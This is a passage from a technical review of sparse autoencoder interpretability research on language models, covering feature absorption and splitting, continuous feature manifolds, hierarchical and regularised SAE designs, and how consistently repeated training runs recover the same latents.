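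Bricken and colleagues' account could produce the same result. Suppose the model has a separate, indivisible feature for each of many scientists, with the direction $(u + r_i)/\sqrt{2}$. The features share the part $u$ because they make similar words more likely, and $r_i$ is specific to each scientist. A meta-SAE with too few meta-latents to represent every $r_i$ would learn $u$ and explain half of the variance. If the model instead has a general feature for scientists, $u$, and adds $r_i$ for the individual, the SAE latent that combines them would have the same direction, and the meta-SAE would again find $u$. The decomposition depends only on the latents' directions, which are the same in both cases.

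Intervening on one component could distinguish these readings. Some evidence of this kind already exists for first-letter components. The parts for words that start with E or R look like absorption, and Chanin and colleagues showed that, for the word "short", the model used the latent's first-letter component for spelling and didn't need the rest. This supports Till's reading in the case of spelling. The "scientist" and "Germany" components would need the same test.

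In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) tried to make latents harder to break down by training an SAE on GPT-2 large together with a meta-SAE and penalising the SAE for decoder directions that the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct. At the best setting, the average correlation between the firing of different latents fell by 7.5%, and a score for how well descriptions of the latents fit their behaviour rose by 7.6%, but reconstruction error also rose by 9.3%. Some increase in error is expected if the penalty breaks up combinations, because the SAE could still use only 64 latents per token.

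A stronger penalty made the latents more correlated and raised the error by 13–20%. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even when what they share reflects real structure in the data. Levinson also accepts that a latent for Einstein "may still be a good use" of a place in the dictionary.

In Levinson's examples, general latents gave way to more specific ones under such a penalty. A latent for the word "too", for instance, was replaced by one for "too" meaning "excessively" and one for "too" meaning "also". If latents were mostly combinations, one might expect the penalty to bring back more general latents instead. But Levinson found these examples by searching for latents that corresponded to several in the new SAE, so they can't show how often general latents returned.

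### Latents that tile a continuous surface

The explanations so far assume that a model's features can be counted, but feature manifolds are different because their values lie along a continuous curve or surface. Latents "tile" a manifold when each covers a small region. In Michaud and colleagues' example of a circle, adding latents only shortened the arc that each one covered.

A latent for a shorter arc of the circle adds little that is new, but an arc is not a component of the circle in the way that "blue" is a component of "blue square". If an SAE has four evenly spaced latents on the circle, any further direction on it is within 45 degrees of one of them, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.71. At the threshold for GPT-2, stitching would classify every additional latent as a reconstruction latent, and a researcher might mistake this for ordinary feature splitting.

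Tiling could also explain some of the incompleteness. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss from a feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that an SAE finds grows in proportion to its width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, adding latents to common features keeps paying off for so long that the number of features found grows only as

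$$N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, the exponent would be 0.7, and a dictionary ten times as wide would find only about five times as many features.

Two results give reason to doubt that this happens on a large scale. When features also varied in strength, the SAEs stopped dividing them at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues also looked for tightly packed latents in Gemma Scope and found that, in some SAEs, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined further, all of those neighbours had stopped firing.

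### Continuous surfaces in real models

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, the most thorough study of such a feature, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

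Ten latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, covered this curve. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, that overlapped with its neighbours' ranges. For most counts, two latents were active, and their relative strength indicated the position between them.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the curve. Within the six dimensions, they replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, which changed the model's prediction of whether the line should break. Removing the six dimensions seriously worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

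The model uses attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to compare the count with the line width. Some of these heads rotate the whole curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. One can describe this as interactions between ten latents, but describing it as a single rotation of one curve is much simpler, which favours treating the curve as the unit.

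In Michaud and colleagues' model, larger dictionaries could divide the curve ever more finely. But Gurnee and colleagues found that latents covered nearly the same ranges in dictionaries of three sizes, so they call this division "in some sense canonical". They suspect that the start of the line, where the count can't go any lower, anchors it. There was also some splitting by line width. Among latents for roughly the same counts, one was active at all widths, another mainly in wide lines, and a third mainly near the end of the line.

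Here, different dictionaries learn the same set of latents even though the underlying quantity is continuous, so such a match is not enough to show that a model has separate units.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved surfaces for years, ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained SAEs of five designs to see how the latents divided these surfaces. The SAEs showed what they call dilution, in which many latents with overlapping roles share a surface, and rebuilding a surface took far more latents than it has dimensions. In the best case, which they call capture, a small group of latents would span the dimensions of a surface and fire together at every point on it. In a third pattern, shattering, separate latents cover separate regions.

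Some of the latents for years followed the last digit and fired on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. One dictionary therefore divided the same quantity in two ways. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the geometric object, rather than the single direction, as the basic unit.

### Testing whether a curve is continuous

Studies of how a model represents the days of the week show how hard it is to establish that a feature is continuous. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday and found that the model's predictions changed smoothly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, studied the same model and concluded that the days are seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

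Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the days-of-the-week circle in equal increments. When they did this at an early layer, the model's output changed in steps, staying nearly constant near each day and shifting quickly between days. At a late layer, the output changed more smoothly. The contrast between days and gaps grew as the activity passed through more layers, so a late intervention may look smooth because few layers remain to produce the steps. This may explain why Bhalla and colleagues, who worked at layer 19 of 32, saw no steps.

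Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between the days on the circle have meaning. If the circle were continuous, Monday evening might lie between Monday and Tuesday. Adding a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving an activation along the circle barely changed the departure hour the model predicted for a train, whereas moving it in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. The activations also formed seven clusters in ordinary web text, with little in between.

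A smooth curve through a set of averages is therefore weak evidence of a continuum. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. They found that the averages for table columns and for the depth of nested brackets lay mostly along one dimension, but they caution that individual tokens might not lie close to such a line. In one of the Gemma models, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 stood apart, so the line may mostly reflect whether a token is inside brackets at all. They found no orderly curve for the size of numbers, even though a probe could predict the size from the activations to some extent.

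*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) shows that the shapes its method finds in three small models fit badly once the labels are shuffled, so the method doesn't impose them on whatever data it is given. This control is useful, but it doesn't test whether the shapes are continuous, because seven separate points for the days of the week would also pass it if they were in calendar order.

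The case for a continuum is stronger when the quantity itself has no natural steps. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes curved surfaces that represent a language model's beliefs about a probability distribution, including its mean, which can take any value, unlike a day of the week. Researchers would still need to check that values between those tested have intermediate effects.

It is also unclear how much of a computation such a surface contains. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?". The model represents the numbers in these questions partly as positions on several circles. Training it to make the circles more regular, without training it on the answers, raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, about as much as ordinary training did. But when they copied the improved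 circles into the original model, its accuracy rose only to 37.3%.

The training must therefore have changed something else that mattered more. This counts against treating the circles as self-contained units that hold everything the model needs for this task. It doesn't show that the model ignores the circles, because the copied activations represented the same months and numbers as before, only more cleanly.

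### What would be the unit on a continuous surface

If a feature is continuous, any division of it into ranges is partly a matter of convention. One dictionary might have a single latent for character counts from 35 to 55, while another might have two, for 35 to 45 and 45 to 55. Both could describe the count equally well. There would then be no fact about which latents are the model's real ones, even if training favoured a particular division.

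The ranges also fail the test for a discrete functional unit, because a count can't change from 40 to 50 without turning some of the range latents down and others up. The curve as a whole meets the test much better. Gurnee and colleagues could change the model's count by intervening in six dimensions, and removing those dimensions mostly affected line breaks, so the count looks like one functional unit with many possible values.

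This supports Leask and colleagues' view of the latents, since no width would give the right number of ranges, but it doesn't support the stronger conclusion that the model has no units. It fits Bricken and colleagues' allowance for feature manifolds, but not their hope that latents stop splitting once they reach the finest features. Till defines a true feature as a direction that represents one clear quantity, and this definition would only need "direction" changed to "surface".

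The weekday evidence favours discrete units, at least in the early layers. But an SAE might well have seven latents for the days and ten for the character count, and researchers could not tell from the two lists that only the weekday latents follow boundaries in the model. They have to test the points in between, as Gupta and colleagues did.

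## Whether changed training methods and repeated runs give the same features

If the training objective causes splitting and absorption, a better objective should remove them. If the model also has fixed units, all sufficiently good methods should find the same ones, and so should repeated runs of a single method. Researchers have made far more progress on removing absorption than on showing that their methods give the same features.

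### Nested dictionaries

The best-known new objective is that of the Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train nested dictionaries of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. If $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents, the main part of the loss is

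$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - \hat{x}_{m_i}\|_2^2$$

An L1 penalty or a limit on the number of active latents keeps the code sparse. The smallest dictionary has to cover everything with few latents, so its latents tend to be general.

Chanin and colleagues' toy model shows why these general latents keep firing. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for the parent $u$ but none for the child $v$. On an input with both, the dictionary's squared error is 1 if the parent latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Parent and child occur together on 5% of inputs, so full absorption would add 0.05 to the average loss. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and two nested dictionaries, it would reduce the sparsity penalty by at most 0.01, so absorption would no longer lower the total loss.

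Bussmann and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with a Matryoshka SAE on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. The ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. They also studied a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the female-word latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general female-word latent that still fired on "Lily".

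On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs. Both had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. The ordinary SAE needed about three latents per first letter, while the Matryoshka SAE needed one. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

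Nesting has drawbacks, however. It protects a general latent only from latents outside the smallest dictionary that contains it, so latents that enter at the same level can still absorb each other's content. Drawing the dictionary sizes at random avoids this, but Bussmann and colleagues used fixed sizes for Gemma. Nesting also pulls a general latent's direction towards those of its common children, because the smallest dictionary has no other way to represent them. In the toy example, the best single direction for that dictionary lies about 13 degrees from $u$, towards $v$. The larger dictionaries pull the latent back towards $u$, but it may still be slightly off.

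Bussmann and colleagues also report large gains on two tests of whether removing a few latents removes the intended concept and little else. These gains are now weaker evidence because Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on both tests can fall as an SAE trains and recommended against using either test. Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure.

### Trees, similar directions and graphs

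Matryoshka SAEs only sort latents into levels, while Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE also gives each latent at most one parent. A gate sets a latent to zero whenever its parent is off, and the loss counts the reconstruction error after each level of the tree. Training periodically assigns latents that have stopped firing to new parents, favouring parents on whose inputs the loss has been high. Cao and colleagues report that latents with the same parent fire together less than 3% of the time, which suggests that they divide the parent's cases between them. The rigid structure leaves many latents dead.

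Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, assume no tree. They blame absorption on objectives that score each input separately, since nothing in such an objective requires one latent to represent a property on every input. Their method, cross-sample consistency regularisation, finds for each latent the one with the most similar decoder direction and adds the penalty

$$\rho^2\left(\|z_1\|_2 + \|z_2\|_2\right)$$

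where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions (or zero if it is negative), and $z_1$ and $z_2$ list the two latents' activities over a batch.

In an example batch of 100 inputs, 25 contain the parent feature and 5 of those also contain the child. With one latent per feature, the two norms are $\sqrt{25}$ and $\sqrt{5}$, which sum to 7.24. With full absorption, the parent latent fires on 20 inputs and the child latent fires on 5 with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, so the norms are $\sqrt{20}$ and $\sqrt{10}$, which sum to 7.63. The new penalty is therefore lower for the faithful solution, unlike the L1 penalty. The factor $\rho^2$ widens the difference because it is zero for the faithful pair and 0.5 for the absorbed pair.

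Jin and colleagues trained five SAEs of each design on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 100. The designs included OrtSAE, which penalises similar decoder directions regardless of the latents' activity. The similarity column gives the average similarity of a latent to its nearest neighbour. The output score is 1 if the SAE's reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

| Design | Absorption | Latents per letter | Similarity | Output score |
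|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.963 |

Absorption differs between BatchTopK and the other designs by far more than it varies between runs. This is not true of splitting, and there was little splitting to remove at this L0. Absorption also depends a good deal on the model. With BatchTopK, it was 0.147 on Llama-3-8B and 0.007 on Qwen3-8B.

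Till proposed pushing decoder directions apart to see whether reconstruction suffers. Here the similarity column shows a drop of two thirds, while the output score stayed the same. This favours Till, but the evidence is weaker because Jin and colleagues chose the largest penalty that did not hurt reconstruction. Doubling that penalty lowered the output score to 0.952. Levinson's penalty, which had a similar aim, also raised the reconstruction error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress features that are distinct but have similar directions.

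Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, argue that a single parent is too few for some features. Their adaptive graph SAE allows none, one or several, and alternates between inferring a graph from the latents and retraining the latents to fit it. A set of parents has to meet three conditions:

1. All the parents are usually active when the child is.
2. The parents' combined contribution to the reconstruction resembles the child's.
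3. Adding the child reduces the reconstruction error beyond what the parents achieve alone.

The set of parents must also do better than the alternatives, including smaller sets and no parents. The method then removes the part of the child's direction that aligns with the parents and returns it to them, which directly reverses absorption.

On Gemma-2-2B, Shen and colleagues measured absorption of 9% for their method, 51% for an ordinary SAE, 13% for a Matryoshka SAE and 5% for a Tree SAE. Of the 30,720 latents in the final dictionary, 65% had neither parents nor children, 18% had one parent, 5% had several parents, and 12% had children but no parents.

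### Whether the hierarchy was found or imposed

All of these methods can reduce absorption, so describing a model with a sparse dictionary doesn't have to leave gaps in general latents. But the hierarchies these methods produce may not exist in the model. In a Tree SAE, a child never fires without its parent because the gate prevents it. A parent may also have many children because its inputs were hard to reconstruct, since the procedure sends spare latents there.

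Tests on artificial data can show whether a method finds a structure that is there. Shen and colleagues built data from 24 features, eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two. Their method identified the parents correctly for all 24 features and rejected all 32 decoy relations. The Tree SAE and another tree-shaped design got 8 and 10 features right, mostly those without parents. But in these data a child feature can occur only when all its parents do, which is exactly what Shen and colleagues' method assumes.

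The number of recovered features is more informative. The ordinary SAE found all 24, the Matryoshka SAE found 19 and the Tree SAE only 10, so assuming the wrong structure led to fewer recovered features than assuming none. In Bussmann and colleagues' data, however, the Matryoshka SAE did better than the ordinary one, so a design's success in such small tests depends heavily on how its designers build the data.

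*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more neutral test. It uses activations generated from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with two thirds of the features arranged in trees. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than there are features. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. SAEs based on matching pursuit reconstructed the activations well by exploiting chance overlaps between directions, without learning the features. No design recovered the features perfectly.

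Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement. Its features are linear and discrete by construction, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model, but success doesn't show that a real model has such features. Running each method on data without any hierarchy would also help, because a method that reports a tree there too would give no evidence of a tree in Gemma. Shen and colleagues' decoys are a step in this direction, and their method can at least report that a latent has no parent.

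For real activations, Shen and colleagues checked the relations on new text. About 70% of those in their graph passed all three checks, compared with 41% for a graph they built afterwards from an ordinary SAE's latents. Two of the checks resemble the conditions the method uses to build its graph, so high scores on those are less surprising. In the third, a language model read descriptions of the latents and judged whether the relation made sense. It accepted 77% of the single-parent relations in their graph and 69% of those from the ordinary SAE. Since the ordinary SAE was not trained to form a hierarchy, this small gap suggests that at least some of the relations come from the activations and not from the new objective.

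Even a real relation between parent and child latents may not link a general feature to a specific one. In Shen and colleagues' graph, a latent for appellants in lawsuits has three parents: latents for appellate expressions, forms of the word "appeal", and parties to a lawsuit. All three parents fired together on 448 tokens, and the child fired on 442 of those. A latent for "blue square" would be related to latents for "blue" and "square" in the same way. The graph shows that the child depends on all three parents, but the child could be either a feature of its own or a combination, in Till's sense, that the SAE has learned.

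Interventions support the repaired latents more directly. When Shen and colleagues turned off the main repaired latent for each of the 26 first letters, the model's score for the right letter fell by 3.91 logits on average, compared with 3.23 for an ordinary SAE's latents. Adding the repaired latent also had a stronger effect on average, and both effects were stronger for 21 of the 26 letters. For spelling, the repaired latents are closer to what the model uses, as one would expect if they had regained absorbed content.

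### How much repeated runs agree

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder directions and pairing by decoder directions gave it the same partner, and both its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the partner's.

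By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these latents had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in another run responded to fragments of longer words.

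Larger dictionaries agreed less across runs, the opposite of what we would expect if SAEs approached a fixed set of features as they grew. Agreement also fell when Paulo and Belrose allowed more active latents per input. Absorption tends to become rarer in that case, so it is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

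Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They measure agreement with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of $m$ latents with decoder directions $a_i$ and $a'_j$, all of length one, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|a_i \cdot a'_{\pi(i)}\right|$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing the latents one to one. The score is 1 if the dictionaries contain the same directions in any order. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80, after Song and colleagues had picked the settings that gave the highest score.

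An average similarity of 0.80 could arise if 70% of the latents had a partner with a similarity of 0.95 and the other 30% had one with 0.45, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the latents recur. Similarity also varied widely with frequency, averaging 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common.

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency routinely and design SAEs to improve it. If each run gives different latents, nobody can replicate a finding about a particular latent, and researchers have to interpret a new dictionary after every run. Researchers who steer a model or remove knowledge from it also assume that the chosen latent is more than an accident of one run. Song and colleagues answer the objection that an SAE need only be useful by arguing that a useful description is more valuable if its parts are stable, especially when a safety claim depends on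 it. They accept that single runs are fine for exploration.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct the same data exactly with $k$ active latents per input. They must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if different codes always produce different activations and the data contain enough combinations of active latents. SAEs for language models do not reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem describes an ideal case that they may approach.

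### Latents that move within a shared subspace

In the largest study of seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%, where it levelled off.

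Removing unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even with four times as many unstable ones removed, which roughly made up for their firing less often. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

The individual directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but as a group these latents occupied much the same subspace, which had fewer effective dimensions than the subspace of the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane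 differently.

Those 20 features were as discrete as the rest, so disagreement between runs doesn't show that a model lacks discrete features. Song and colleagues found something similar when they trained SAEs with 160 latents for 80 true features. The SAEs' average similarity was 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other. Each run had a good latent for nearly every feature, but the runs used their spare latents differently.

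### When runs agree on the wrong latents

Agreement between runs isn't reliable evidence of discrete functional units either, because the runs can share the same error. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, training favours absorption, so we should expect it in every run. Two SAEs with this absorption would have the same four decoder directions and a PW-MCC of 1, even though one of those directions would be a mixture of parent and child, with a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to the child's true direction. PW-MCC also ignores when latents fire, so it would not detect that the parent latent fails to fire when the child feature is present.

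Real SAEs raise the same worry. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the classic L1 design was the most stable, with 81% of latents recurring in nearly every run at an L0 of 62. Paulo and Belrose also found it more stable than TopK. Yet the L1 penalty is the one for which Chanin and colleagues and Dorrell proved that faithful pairs of parent and child latents are not optimal. Its stability may partly reflect a strong preference for particular distortions. (Song and colleagues rank TopK above L1, possibly because their L1 SAEs had many latents that rarely fired, so even the ranking of designs is unsettled.)

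Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that all its SAEs started from the same seed, so similarities between them may overstate how much independent runs would agree. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that nesting in Matryoshka SAEs keeps early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same latents will reappear in another run or at another sparsity level.

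Still, the stable latents of the trained GPT-2 depend on something it has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still received convincing automatic descriptions. But what the model has learned need not consist of separate units. The crosscoder latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count were also much the same across dictionaries, and they covered a continuous curve.

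### What convergence would favour fixed units

Agreement between methods with different biases would be stronger evidence. The L1 penalty rewards combining features, C²R penalises similar directions, and Matryoshka training favours general latents. If all three produced latents that had the same directions and fired on the same tokens, no single bias could easily explain the match. The match should also improve with more data and wider dictionaries, at least for features common enough to learn, and disappear for models with random weights. Interventions between neighbouring latents should show steps, as they did for the days of the week.

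First-letter features come closest to this standard. Matryoshka SAEs, C²R and adaptive graph SAEs make different assumptions, and none uses spelling labels in training. All three largely restore the general letter latents in Gemma-2-2B. Linear probes find the same directions, and the ablations for "short" show that the model can use one of them. This is good evidence that "starts with S" is a unit in at least some of Gemma's layers, even though an ordinary SAE divides it.

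This comparison is missing for most other features. Jin and colleagues compare the designs' scores but not their latents, so we don't know whether a Matryoshka SAE and a C²R SAE share most of their dictionaries or only the letter features. If each design's latents matched only those from its own reruns, the units would reflect the design rather than the model. If the designs shared general latents but divided the specific ones differently, the evidence would support fixed units only at the general level. If they shared subspaces but not directions, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for the unstable latents of a single design, the subspace would be a better candidate for the model's unit than any latent within it.

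## Whether the model uses its features at one level of generality

Gemma appears to use a general first-letter direction when it spells "short". It may use the same activations differently in ordinary text, where a word's meaning usually matters more than its spelling. Researchers have to intervene on a model or examine its weights to find out whether its later parts use a general feature, a specific one or both.

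### The output effects of split latents

The best evidence that split latents differ in function comes from Bricken and colleagues' latents for "the", which make different next words more likely in different fields, such as "dataset" in machine learning. These effects are logit weights, the amounts by which a latent's activity raises or lowers each token's logit. In a one-layer model, the latent's decoder direction almost entirely determines these weights, because the remaining steps to the output are nearly all linear.

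If the direction for "the" in machine learning text is the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for machine learning, its logit weights are the sum of theirs. It can then favour "dataset" without being a dedicated feature, so the difference in effects is as consistent with Till's combinations as with dedicated features.

Logit weights are also noisy. When Bricken and colleagues compared latents for Arabic script from two separately trained models, the latents' activity correlated at 0.91, but their logit weights correlated at only 0.23. Both latents strongly favoured Arabic tokens, and the low correlation came from small effects on many other tokens. Some of the difference between two split latents could be noise of this kind.

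Other splits produce latents with nearly the same effect on the output. In the formal model of splitting in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), the narrow latents keep the broad latent's decoder direction and divide its inputs between them, so they all have the same effect on different inputs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a real pair that comes close to this. The two latents fire in different contexts around determiners (words such as "the" and "this"). Adding one latent's direction raised the logit of "aim" by 0.56, adding the other's raised it by 0.61, and their overall effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94. The paper calls this functional sharding. Because the two latents differ mainly in the contexts where they fire, they should not be counted as separate functional units.

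The base64 latents for letters and digits are an intermediate case, because their effects are nearly the same except on digits. Splitting can therefore imply different things about function, and researchers have to check the effects case by case.

### Controls with random weights

An SAE's latents reflect both the text and what the model has learned from it. To separate the two, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret these latents. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

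This contrast is weaker in larger models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, the latents of the trained and random versions were about equally easy to describe. But in the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random versions mostly responded to only one or a few.

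Latents from a network with random weights can be easy to describe even though the network has not learned to use anything, so being easy to describe does not make a latent a functional unit. A random-weight network would also be a useful control for splitting. If latents for "the" also split by subject in that network, the only evidence that the trained model had learned the distinction would be the match between the split and the trained model's predictions.

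Interventions also need controls. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. One baseline had fixed random decoder directions, another had a fixed random encoder, and a third kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge, the baselines scored 0.73 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

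The third baseline is less random than it sounds, because a unit-length direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6. Large dictionaries can also do well with poor directions. Shi and colleagues discuss a distribution for which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two. Even so, a successful edit clearly isn't enough to show that the latents involved are units of the model.

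### Training on what the model does

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, made the output part of the training objective. They put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting predictions $\hat{y}$ with the original predictions $y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

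The training loss replaces the reconstruction error with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and keeps the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\phi$. An SAE might produce the right predictions through computations the original model never uses, so a second version also penalises errors in the activations of later layers.

Three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts. The ordinary SAE had 26,000 live latents and an L0 of 69. The purely end-to-end SAE had 22,000 and an L0 of 28, and the end-to-end SAE with an additional penalty had 15,000 and an L0 of 37. Much of what an ordinary SAE represents therefore seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

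The end-to-end SAEs also showed signs of less splitting. On average, a latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour was 0.17 lower in the purely end-to-end SAE than in the ordinary one, and 0.04 lower in the version with the additional penalty. The ordinary SAE had separate latents for phrases such as "killed by", "directed by" and "posted by", while the version with the additional penalty had latents that fired on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. But similarity is only a proxy for splitting, and one part of a map of the decoder directions showed the opposite pattern. In that part, which mostly concerned the start of a new text, the version with the additional penalty had 48 latents and the ordinary SAE had two. The new objective seems to have changed where latents split as well as how much.

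End-to-end training doesn't determine the right granularity. In all three designs, a wider initial dictionary left more live latents at the end of training. The L1 penalty still favours one latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square", as long as the predictions come out the same. Purely end-to-end SAEs with different seeds learned quite different latents, so the predictions don't single out one set. The additional penalty made the latents more stable, but it did so by tying them to the model's activations again.

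A later method keeps the usual reconstruction loss but selects latents by their estimated effect on the model's output. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling train a Matryoshka SAE and score the latents in its smallest dictionary. The score multiplies a latent's activity by how steeply the model's prediction loss changes along the latent's decoder direction, which approximates the effect of removing the latent. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, freeze those latents' encoder weights, and retrain everything else from scratch.

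After seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents were in the core for both of the last two rounds. New SAEs built around these latents had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but their latents were much harder to describe at the lowest L0. As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE with a random core of the same size. This SAE gradually stopped using its core, while an SAE with the selected core kept using its own.

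This control is rather easy to beat, because random encoder weights make poor detectors. A core drawn at random from the latents of a trained SAE would be a better comparison. The method also can't show that the model relies more on general features than specific ones, because it draws the core only from the smallest dictionary, whose latents Matryoshka training makes general. A specific latent from a larger dictionary would never enter the core, however large its effect on the output.

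### Measuring a latent's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measure what a latent can do from the model's weights, without running any text through it. One of their measures concerns the attention heads in the next layer. A head forms a query at one token and compares it with keys at other tokens to decide where to take information from. If latent $i$ adds $q_i$ to the query and latent $j$ adds $k_j$ to a key, the score for the pair is

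$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

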